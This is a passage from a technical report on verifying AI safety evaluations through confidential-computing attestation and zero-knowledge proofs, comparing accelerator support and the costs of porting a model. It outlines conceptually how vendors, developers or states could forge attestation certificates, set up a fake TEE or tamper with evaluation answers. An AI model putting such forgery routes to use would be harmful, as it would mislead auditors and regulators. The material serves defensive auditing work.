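The number of people who could certify a false key also matters. For its network switch trays, NVIDIA documents that separate certificate authorities for each manufacturing facility certify the devices directly. Gu and colleagues report that the GPU's certificate chain contains a similar "provisioner" certificate. If GPU production works the same way, one corrupt employee or intruder at a factory might be able to do this.

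*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* points out that nothing in the protocol prevents a manufacturer and a spy agency from issuing valid attestations together. They wouldn't necessarily be able to decrypt a TEE that was already running, but they could set up a fake one. In an evaluation, the fake TEE could also collect the weights and test questions, because both sides would encrypt them for it.

A matching hash shows that the GPU runs the firmware NVIDIA published, but because that firmware is closed, outsiders can't easily check that it is trustworthy. An auditor might persuade a vendor to open its factories and code, but Gloria Z notes that everyone else would then have to trust the auditor.

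### Why a vendor might not cheat

A chip maker that forged a report would risk its whole confidential-computing business for one safety score. This is a good reason to trust it in ordinary circumstances, but the deterrent depends on the chance of getting caught. A key made on a laptop leaves no trace on any server, so evidence of the forgery would probably have to come from a whistleblower, or from a public model that behaves much worse than expected from its certified score.

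Trask and colleagues argue that closed firmware is less dangerous than it sounds because every customer gets the same version, so a cloud operator can't prepare a special version for a particular victim. Researchers anywhere can also study the shared version. However, a chip maker could write firmware that misbehaves only when it receives a secret signal, and a forger with a certified key doesn't need to change the firmware.

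Their other argument is that a cheating cloud provider would need the chip maker's help. This doesn't cover a developer who cheats with the CPU maker's help but without the cloud provider's.

Some of these companies have also invested in the developers they would be vouching for. In November 2025, NVIDIA announced that it would invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft up to $5 billion. Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of capacity on Microsoft's cloud. Amazon and Google had already invested in Anthropic. After OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of it. That same month, AMD gave OpenAI the right to acquire about 10% of AMD's shares if the two companies met certain targets.

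These stakes mean an auditor can't assume the vendor is indifferent to the result. They don't make fraud likely, since a forged certificate could cost an investor far more than a poor safety score. The vendors also aren't fully independent of each other, because NVIDIA agreed in September 2025 to buy $5 billion of Intel shares. An auditor should list such ties beside the certificate and avoid a cloud owned by one of the developer's large investors.

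### Commercial audits, regulators and rival states

In a commercial audit, the developer is the party most likely to cheat, and to do so it would have to persuade a much larger supplier to commit fraud. Trusting Intel or AMD therefore seems reasonable, provided the developer isn't also the chip maker or the cloud provider. Gloria Z warns that people in commercial settings neglect updates and revocations because they are a nuisance, so carelessness is probably a bigger risk than collusion between the developer and a supplier.

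A national regulator has more to lose from a false score, but it also has powers that a private auditor lacks. It could inspect how a vendor issues certificates, demand a record of every certified key, and prosecute anyone who lied. These powers are strongest over domestic companies. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American, so a European regulator would have to make inspections and access to key records a condition of accepting their certificates.

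The arguments for trusting vendors mostly fail between rival states. A government could secretly order a vendor to forge reports, and the vendor might fear refusing more than getting caught. Using several vendors adds no protection if the same government can instruct them all. The US government also took a stake of about 10% in Intel in August 2025. China would have good reason to doubt an American report about an American model, and the United States would have similar reason to doubt a report from a Chinese chip. A vendor under orders could also revoke the certificates of uncompromised machines to make a rival appear to be cheating.

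Gloria Z thinks relying only on vendors from one country is probably unacceptable for a treaty. David (in Somerville) (2026) writes in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the technical tools aren't ready for a treaty. A pause on training today would probably mean shutting data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. David disclaims expertise, but that assessment fits the attacks on current hardware.

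### Two vendors' hardware

Repeating an evaluation on another vendor's hardware makes a false score harder to pass off. Suppose each of two CPU makers has an independent 1% chance of helping a cheat. If the auditor requires a certificate from both, the chance that both are false is

$$0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.01\%$$

The chance that at least one maker can steal the weights and questions, however, rises from 1% to

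$$1 - 0.99^2 \approx 2\%$$

The score calculation fails if one government can give orders to both makers, as with Intel and AMD. If only the CPU changes between runs, both runs also still rely on NVIDIA.

The auditor has to decide how far apart two honest scores can be. Suppose a forged result shows two bad answers out of 500 and an honest second run shows ten. If the answers vary independently, two honest runs with 12 bad answers between them would split at least this unevenly about 4% of the time, so the auditor would have grounds for suspicion but not proof. With 5,000 questions and the same rates of bad answers, the split would be 20 to 100, which would leave almost no doubt.

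### Open designs and other people's endorsements

OpenTitan and Caliptra are open designs for a root of trust, the small circuit that holds a device's first key and checks its first software, so anyone can inspect them for backdoors. Gloria Z reports that some open designs are already in commercial products, including Chromebooks, but fabrication remains opaque, so a buyer can't easily tell whether the factory built the published circuit. An open root of trust also doesn't let anyone inspect the rest of the GPU's firmware or the CPU's memory encryption.

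A physically unclonable function could derive a chip's key from tiny, accidental differences between chips, so the manufacturer would never have to generate a key and fuse it in. Somebody still has to record which public keys belong to real chips. If only the manufacturer keeps that record, it could add a false key.

An independent body could also endorse each device's key, much as the schemes against physical attacks endorse a CPU's identifier. A key held on a laptop would then fail the auditor's check, even if NVIDIA had certified it. The auditor would still have to trust that NVIDIA hadn't kept a copy of the real chip's key. The Open Compute Project, which publishes open hardware standards, has a specification for letting parties other than the manufacturer endorse a device's identity. NVIDIA's BlueField-3 network processor accepts customers' certificate chains, but the company's external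 root-of-trust chips accept only NVIDIA's.

### The auditor's own machine

An auditor who buys the server, installs the software and starts the run doesn't need a signature to know that the run took place. Outsiders would have to trust the auditor, as they do financial auditors. Attestation would then mainly protect the developer's weights from the auditor, though an auditor with an interposer could still try to steal them.

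An auditor can save computation by repeating only a sample of the questions on its own machine. If a forger had used a more cautious model to write all 500 answers, repeating a handful of questions would probably reveal it. A careful forger would change only eight answers, reducing the number of bad ones from ten to two. Repeating 50 randomly chosen questions would then have a 57% chance of including at least one changed answer, and repeating 200 would have a 98% chance. The auditor has to use the same settings and random seed as the original run, and allow for small differences from rounding.

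*Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) lists sampled recomputation and zero-knowledge proofs among the possible checks for a treaty.

### Proofs that need no trusted chip

A developer can use a zero-knowledge proof to show, without revealing the weights, that a committed model gave a particular answer. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains that this guarantee depends on cryptographic assumptions instead of trust in a chip vendor.

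The developer first rewrites the model's calculations as equations over a finite set of whole numbers. It must then show that it knows intermediate values that satisfy all the equations. Checking each equation would take too long, so the verifier uses random challenges. One method, sumcheck, checks a claimed sum of $2^n$ terms in $n$ short rounds, so a million terms need only about 20 rounds. A developer with a wrong total would almost certainly fail one of the challenges.

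South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) applied zero-knowledge proofs to evaluations in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*. They prove each answer separately, then combine the proofs into a claim about the score that includes a hash of the weights. A customer can later ask for a proof of a single answer and check that its hash matches the one in the claim. Their language model had only 250,000 parameters, yet proving one token took 2,781 seconds and needed a 219 GB file. At that rate, proving 500 answers of 100 tokens each would take one machine more than four years.

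Proving inference now takes far less computation than it did then. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) announced FlashProve, which Anthropic built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. The table also includes zkLLM (2024) and *Sable* (2026), which is faster than zkLLM but doesn't yet hide the weights.

| System | Parameters | Tokens proved per second | Hides the weights |
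|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | 250,000 | 0.0004 | Yes |
| zkLLM | 13 billion | 2.6 | Yes |
| *Sable* | 32 billion | About 40–65 | No |
| FlashProve | 400 billion, 17 billion active per token | 110 | Yes |

The systems ran on different hardware and prove slightly different things, so only the large gaps mean much.

Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that FlashProve needs 39 minutes to commit to a model and then proves 110 tokens per second on one H100. A test with 500 requests of 1,024 tokens would therefore take

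$$\frac{500 \times 1{,}024}{110} \approx 4{,}650 \text{ seconds}$$

or about 78 minutes. Including the commitment, the proofs would need just under two hours, or about $6 at $3 per GPU-hour. Checking them would take about 2.4 hours on 24 CPU threads. Proofs are already affordable for a small safety test of an open model this large.

FlashProve would be expensive for large tests. Pogorelec gives its overhead as 72 to 94 times the GPU time of an ordinary run. An evaluation that normally takes 100 GPU-hours would need 7,200 to 9,400 GPU-hours and cost $21,600 to $28,200, compared with about $321 in confidential mode. The multiple may be lower for tests with long answers. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, explains that it is measured against the time a GPU takes to read a prompt, and reading takes much less time per token than writing an answer.

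Song also points out that FlashProve and similar systems prove the computations of a copy of the model that uses whole numbers, while customers get a version that uses floating-point arithmetic. Their outputs can diverge, especially in long answers, so the certified score would apply to the copy. The proof also doesn't cover external tools or human grading.

The software that checks proofs can have bugs too. FlashProve used the proof assistant Lean to verify its protocol, but according to Pogorelec it doesn't guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match. A bug in the verifier could let a false proof through, while a bug in the prover would be more likely to leak weights.

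Proving only part of the calculation takes less work but gives less certainty. In one experiment in *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), sampling reduced the work to 22% of a full proof but would have caught a single faulty piece only 11% of the time. Song's system samples the calculations of the model that customers use. It should catch a provider that swaps the whole model, but Song says it isn't guaranteed to catch small changes to the output. That is a serious gap for a safety test, because changing the first few words of an answer could turn compliance into a refusal.

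Zero-knowledge proofs also expose the test questions to the developer, who has to run the model on them. An evaluator could keep the questions secret by putting the prover inside a CVM. A dishonest chip maker might then steal the questions or the weights, but it couldn't fake the proof. FlashProve feeds the weights through the GPU one group of layers at a time, and confidential mode slows those transfers, so generating the proof inside a CVM would probably take longer than generating it outside one.

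## Which frontier accelerators can produce such a proof

An outsider can obtain and check an attestation report from NVIDIA's recent GPUs, but not yet from Google's TPUs, the chips that normally run Gemini. On NVIDIA hardware, whether this is possible depends on the host CPU, the driver, and how many GPUs the model needs.

| Chip | Who uses it | Can an outsider check the chip's report? |
|---|---|---|
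| NVIDIA Hopper | Google, for the Gemini trial | Yes, for one GPU or a server of eight |
| NVIDIA Blackwell | OpenAI, SpaceXAI, Apple | Yes, for up to eight GPUs with an Intel or AMD CPU; support for 72-GPU racks followed in October 2026 |
| NVIDIA Rubin | Oracle's cloud customers | Announced, but it depends on the exact machine |
| Google TPU | Google, Anthropic | No, by Google's account of November 2025 |
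| AWS Trainium | Anthropic | Unconfirmed |
| AMD Instinct | OpenAI, under a deal starting in 2026 | Unconfirmed |
| Microsoft Maia | Microsoft | Unconfirmed |
| Huawei Ascend | Some Chinese developers | Unconfirmed |
| Cerebras CS-3 | Planned services that pair it with NVIDIA GPUs | Unconfirmed |

"Unconfirmed" means that an auditor should get an answer from the maker before planning a test.

### Three generations of NVIDIA GPUs

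Published accounts of NVIDIA's confidential mode contradict each other, partly because the software was released after the hardware. NVIDIA's documents resolve most of these contradictions.

| | Hopper | Blackwell | Rubin, as announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic between CPU and GPU | Encrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Traffic between GPUs | Unencrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Data in GPU memory | Unencrypted, behind a firewall | Unencrypted, behind a firewall | "Protected", with no mention of encryption |
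| Largest protected group | 8 GPUs | 8 GPUs, with racks of 72 added in October 2026 | 72 GPUs |

Hopper's standard confidential mode gives each CVM one GPU. Models too large for one GPU need the Protected PCIe mode. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) says this mode is limited to air-cooled servers with eight GPUs and four NVLink switches, and one CVM gets all twelve devices. NVIDIA introduced the mode with driver 570 and extended attestation to the switches, so a verifier has to check them as well as the GPUs. Schnabl and colleagues wrote that confidential GPUs had "no multi-GPU support", which was true only of the standard mode.

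Protected PCIe leaves the traffic between the GPUs unencrypted. NVIDIA confirmed in a reply on its forum, in the thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, that a physical attacker could compromise this data, but added that equipment for decoding NVLink may be hard to get because the technology is proprietary. This is somewhat reassuring, but people used to say much the same about tapping server memory, which can now be done for less than $1,000.

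Blackwell has dedicated circuits for encrypting NVLink. Nertney and Mandakolathur described the feature in August 2025, but B200 owners had to wait for a driver. A user in *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* gave a confidential VM eight GPUs, but NVLink didn't appear. NVIDIA promised a later release, and a user later confirmed that driver 590 worked. By July 2026, NVIDIA listed both B200 and B300 servers as supporting eight GPUs with encrypted links.

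Sources also disagree about whether data in GPU memory is encrypted. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* describes it as encrypted. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe the GPU decrypting data on arrival and processing it in a protected region. They briefly mention keys for encrypting "GPU memories", but their step-by-step account fits unencrypted memory much better, for both generations.

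Blackwell can also encrypt the PCIe connection directly, without the slow staging area in shared memory, if the CPU and software support a standard called TDISP. TDISP securely attaches a device to a particular CVM, so it might provide better evidence that the GPU in the attestation report is the one doing the work. The machine used in the Blackwell benchmark didn't yet support TDISP in June 2026.

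Nertney and Mandakolathur list protection against interposers on server memory among NVIDIA's goals for confidential computing. About two months later, the TEE.fail attack broke that protection on Intel machines, and using a newer GPU doesn't fix the vulnerability.

In January 2026, NVIDIA announced the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack with 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 of its own Vera CPUs. According to VentureBeat, the system encrypts every connection in the rack. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes the whole rack as a single security domain. 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Goes Live on Oracle Cloud at Gigawatt Scale* (2026) reports that the rack became generally available on Oracle's cloud on 27 October 2026.

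A rack on sale may not come with confidential mode. Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026) reports that on 21 October NVIDIA extended confidential computing support to Grace Blackwell racks and to eight-GPU Rubin servers with x86 CPUs. The article doesn't mention the Vera Rubin rack. An auditor should look up the exact GPU, firmware and driver in NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* and then ask for a test report.

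The choice of CPU also changes who could forge a certificate. NVIDIA can't sign an Intel or AMD CPU's report, but if Vera's reports rely on NVIDIA's keys, as seems likely, NVIDIA could forge the complete certificate alone. *Nvidia and Oracle bring Vera CPU instances online in multi-gigawatt deployment* (Roach, 2026) reports that Oracle also plans Rubin clusters with Intel's Xeon 6 processors. In those clusters, Intel would sign the CPU's report and NVIDIA the GPU's, although the TEE.fail attack works on Xeon 6.

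In its October announcement, NVIDIA also introduced Confidential Bare Metal, which lets a developer run its own software on a dedicated server without the cloud company's virtualisation layer. In an evaluation, the auditor would need measurements of everything the developer installs, including the operating system.

### Google's TPUs

Google protects TPUs in Private AI Compute, a service that runs Gemini for phone features too demanding to run on the phone. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a "hardened TPU platform" with security comparable to that of a typical TEE, available from the sixth generation (Trillium) onwards. Administrators can't log in to these machines, and the servers check each other's identity before exchanging data.

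The phone doesn't check a TPU's report itself. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, describe the process for the security firm NCC Group:

1. The phone encrypts a request with a public key built into its software.
2. Google's key service holds the private key. It decrypts the request only for a server with a valid token from Borg Prime, the system that manages jobs across Google's network.
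3. Borg Prime issues the token after checking the server's attestation report.
4. The server passes the request through other approved servers to a TPU.

Google calls the attestation "internal-facing" and compares measurements with internal reference values. It also publishes hashes of the software, so outsiders can see which programs Google has approved, but they cannot confirm which one is running. Google planned to let experts inspect the attestation evidence in a later release.

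Ten NCC Group consultants spent 100 working days on the review, including 21 on the overall architecture, which covered the TPU platform. They examined some of the code and cryptography in more detail, but excluded the AMD platform that protects the CPU servers. Their most notable findings included a timing leak that might identify a user under certain conditions, but they considered it hard to exploit.

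Anderson and colleagues conclude that the system strongly protects users against a rogue employee, but that Google as a whole could still defeat it, for example by making Borg Prime issue fraudulent tokens. That limit is reasonable for a phone service, but in an evaluation of Gemini, Google as a whole is the party under test.

TPUs don't yet give users an attestation report they can check. The blogger elsiejang1 writes in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that TPUs don't yet support confidential computing, which is too strong for Google's own service. Tandon, in *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use*, lists confidential TPUs as future work even for a Google private analytics system, which runs entirely on CPUs.

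Giving outsiders access to the TPU's attestation reports would add more credibility to evaluations of Claude than to those of Gemini, because Google would be signing evidence about its own model in Gemini's case. Claude belongs to Anthropic, a separate company, though Google has invested in it. Testing Gemini on NVIDIA hardware would be more independent.

### Trainium, Instinct, Maia, Ascend and Cerebras

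For these five chips, an auditor should ask the maker for a sample report signed by a key inside the accelerator, and for the certificates and reference values needed to check it. The auditor also needs to know whether the hardware encrypts traffic between the accelerator and a CVM, and between accelerators.

A report from the server's CPU can't substitute for one from the GPU. If an AMD Instinct GPU has no protection of its own, whoever controls the host could alter the model's calculations on the GPU, and the CPU's report would still be valid.

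Ownership matters for the other chips too. Amazon, which makes Trainium, has invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft, which makes Maia, has invested in OpenAI. An American regulator would probably not accept Huawei's signature on a report from its Ascend chips.

Voltgrid News' *Cerebras-NVIDIA Collaboration* (2026) reports that on 1 December Cerebras and NVIDIA announced a way to split a model's work between their chips, with NVIDIA's GB300 processing the prompt and the Cerebras CS-3 generating the answer. NVIDIA's attestation could cover only the prompt processing, so someone could tamper with the answer on the CS-3 without changing that attestation. A certificate for such a service therefore needs evidence from both chips.

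### Which models would have to move

OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra and serves it on more than 100,000 Blackwell GPUs in Oracle's cloud, according to 24/7 Wall St. An auditor could therefore test it on the same generation of GPU, but keeping the whole machine the same also depends on the CPU. daily.dev, summarising an NVIDIA announcement, reports that OpenAI runs ChatGPT on GB300 systems, which use NVIDIA's Grace CPU. Confidential mode on Blackwell still required an Intel or AMD CPU in August 2025, and Grace-based systems have been an option only since October 2026. Sina's list of cloud companies that support confidential mode doesn't include Oracle, though the list isn't exhaustive.

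SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI division, may need to change the least to produce attested evaluations. NVIDIA says SpaceXAI is working with Dell to protect model weights at customers' own sites, using Blackwell GPUs with confidential computing. An evaluation run on one of those machines could match the setup these customers use.

Anthropic runs Claude on Trainium, TPUs and NVIDIA GPUs, according to elsiejang1. It could use its existing NVIDIA version for a test, but the certificate would provide little evidence about the answers customers get from the other two chips.

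Gemini normally runs on TPUs and would have to move to GPUs. Google has already done this twice, for the trial with Flash-Lite on an H100 and for customers who run Gemini on their own premises. IT-Online reports that the on-premises version uses Blackwell GPUs with confidential computing. An evaluator could test that version without changing it, and the result would apply directly to those customers but only indirectly to people who use Gemini online.

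Open-weight models are the easiest case, because an auditor can download the weights and choose the machine. Many companies host these models, so there is no single usual hardware, and each host would need its own evidence of what it serves.

### What porting changes

If a developer normally serves a model on TPUs but ports it to a confidential NVIDIA server for a safety test, the certificate proves only what happened on the NVIDIA server. To apply the score to the service that customers use, the developer must also show that the two versions behave alike.

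The TPU version of the weights may need a different file layout or number format, and either would change the hash. An outsider then couldn't match the certificate to that version by comparing hashes. Schnabl and colleagues' preparation protocol could be adapted to certify the conversion, but it wouldn't prove that the two versions give the same answers.

Different chips also use different routines for the same calculation, so rounding can differ and occasionally change an answer. The routines can change even on the same chip, since confidential mode on Blackwell disables multicast. In the Blackwell study, turning on one setting made the SGLang engine replace its routine for 4-bit weights, but speed stayed the same, so an engineer who watched only the speed would have missed the change.

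The serving code changes more. TPUs can't run the CUDA programs that NVIDIA GPUs use, so a developer moving from TPUs to NVIDIA GPUs needs new versions of its custom routines. As in the Gemini trial, these may include secret code that the auditor can't inspect. Even a developer already on NVIDIA hardware may need patches to keep its usual speed in confidential mode.

Comparing scores is a weak way to detect a difference. If the deployed model gives bad answers 2% of the time and the ported one 1%, an evaluator who wants an 80% chance of detecting the gap, at the usual 5% significance level, needs about

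$$\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.02\times0.98+0.01\times0.99)}{(0.02-0.01)^2} \approx 2{,}300$$

prompts on each system, assuming that the answers vary independently. With 500 prompts, the evaluator would probably miss it.

A more sensitive method is to give both versions the same text and compare the probabilities they assign to each possible next word. Small, random differences would suggest rounding, while a consistent shift towards refusing would suggest a different model or prompt. The evaluator should query the deployed version through an ordinary customer account, so the developer can't easily prepare a special version for the comparison. Many services don't reveal these probabilities, so the developer would have to agree to provide them.

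### Apple's deployment at Google Cloud

Porting is not a problem if customers use the same kind of confidential machine as the auditor. Apple's plans suggest that this is practical for a large consumer service. Apple is extending Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests that its devices can't process themselves, to Google's cloud. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) lists Intel TDX, confidential Blackwell GPUs and Google's Titan security chip among the extended service's protections. Apple and Google jointly developed the host software, which is open source.

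This is stronger evidence of commercial readiness than any of the evaluation trials, because Apple relies on the hardware to keep its privacy promises. Lugani and Narjala, who both work for Google, do not say how many GPUs or requests are involved, so the size of the deployment is unclear. The arrangement is designed to protect Apple's users from Google, so if Apple were being tested, the auditor would still need to identify the model and the harness.

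Google's June 2026 announcement also helps with smaller tests. Customers of Confidential Space, the service that hosted the Gemini trial, can now use Intel's verification service instead of Google's. A repeat of the trial could then avoid relying on Google to verify the CVM, though the auditor should confirm that Intel's result also covers the GPU.

Google now also offers confidential machines with a smaller Blackwell GPU, the RTX PRO 6000, in preview. Lugani and Narjala say these use AMD SEV, but don't specify SEV-SNP, the version NVIDIA recommends for protecting memory against changes. An auditor should insist on SEV-SNP, since a certificate depends on memory integrity.

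### Models too large for one server

The eight B200s in the Blackwell study had 183 GB of usable memory each, 1,464 GB in total. A model with two trillion parameters needs about 2,000 GB at 8 bits per weight, so it wouldn't fit. It would fit at 4 bits, but if customers get the 8-bit version, the auditor would be testing a different version.

A 72-GPU rack is a better option where confidential mode supports it. With the same memory per GPU, a rack would have about 13,200 GB, enough to hold several copies of the 8-bit model. The auditor would have to check attestation reports for every GPU, CPU and switch used in the test, and make sure no unapproved device could join during the run.

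The alternative is to connect several eight-GPU servers. One CVM could act as a coordinator:

1. The auditor checks the coordinator's report, including the measurement of the code that will check the other servers.
2. The coordinator sends each server a nonce and checks the reports from its CPU and GPUs.
3. Each server's report includes a fresh public key. The coordinator uses it to set up an encrypted connection, then sends that server its part of the model.
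4. The coordinator runs the harness and lists the hashes of all the reports in the final certificate.

If any server restarts, the coordinator has to stop the test or check the server again. Otherwise, a developer could replace an approved server with an ordinary one halfway through.

This set-up slows data transfer between servers. They normally send data straight from one GPU's memory to another's over the network, but the Blackwell study found that confidential mode blocks this, so the data has to pass through both CPUs, with encryption at each stage.

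How much this matters depends on how the developer divides the model. Suppose each server holds half of the layers, and the first half passes on 16,384 numbers for each token, at two bytes each. For 64 requests at once, that is about 2 MB per step. At the transfer speeds in the study, moving 2 MB between a CPU and a GPU takes about 0.3 milliseconds, while a typical step takes about 20. Many production systems instead use one set of servers to read prompts and another to write answers, and these have to exchange far more data for each request. The study predicts that this arrangement would be harder in confidential mode but didn't measure it. A developer that normally works this way might have to reorganise its serving system for the test, making the tested system less like the one customers use.
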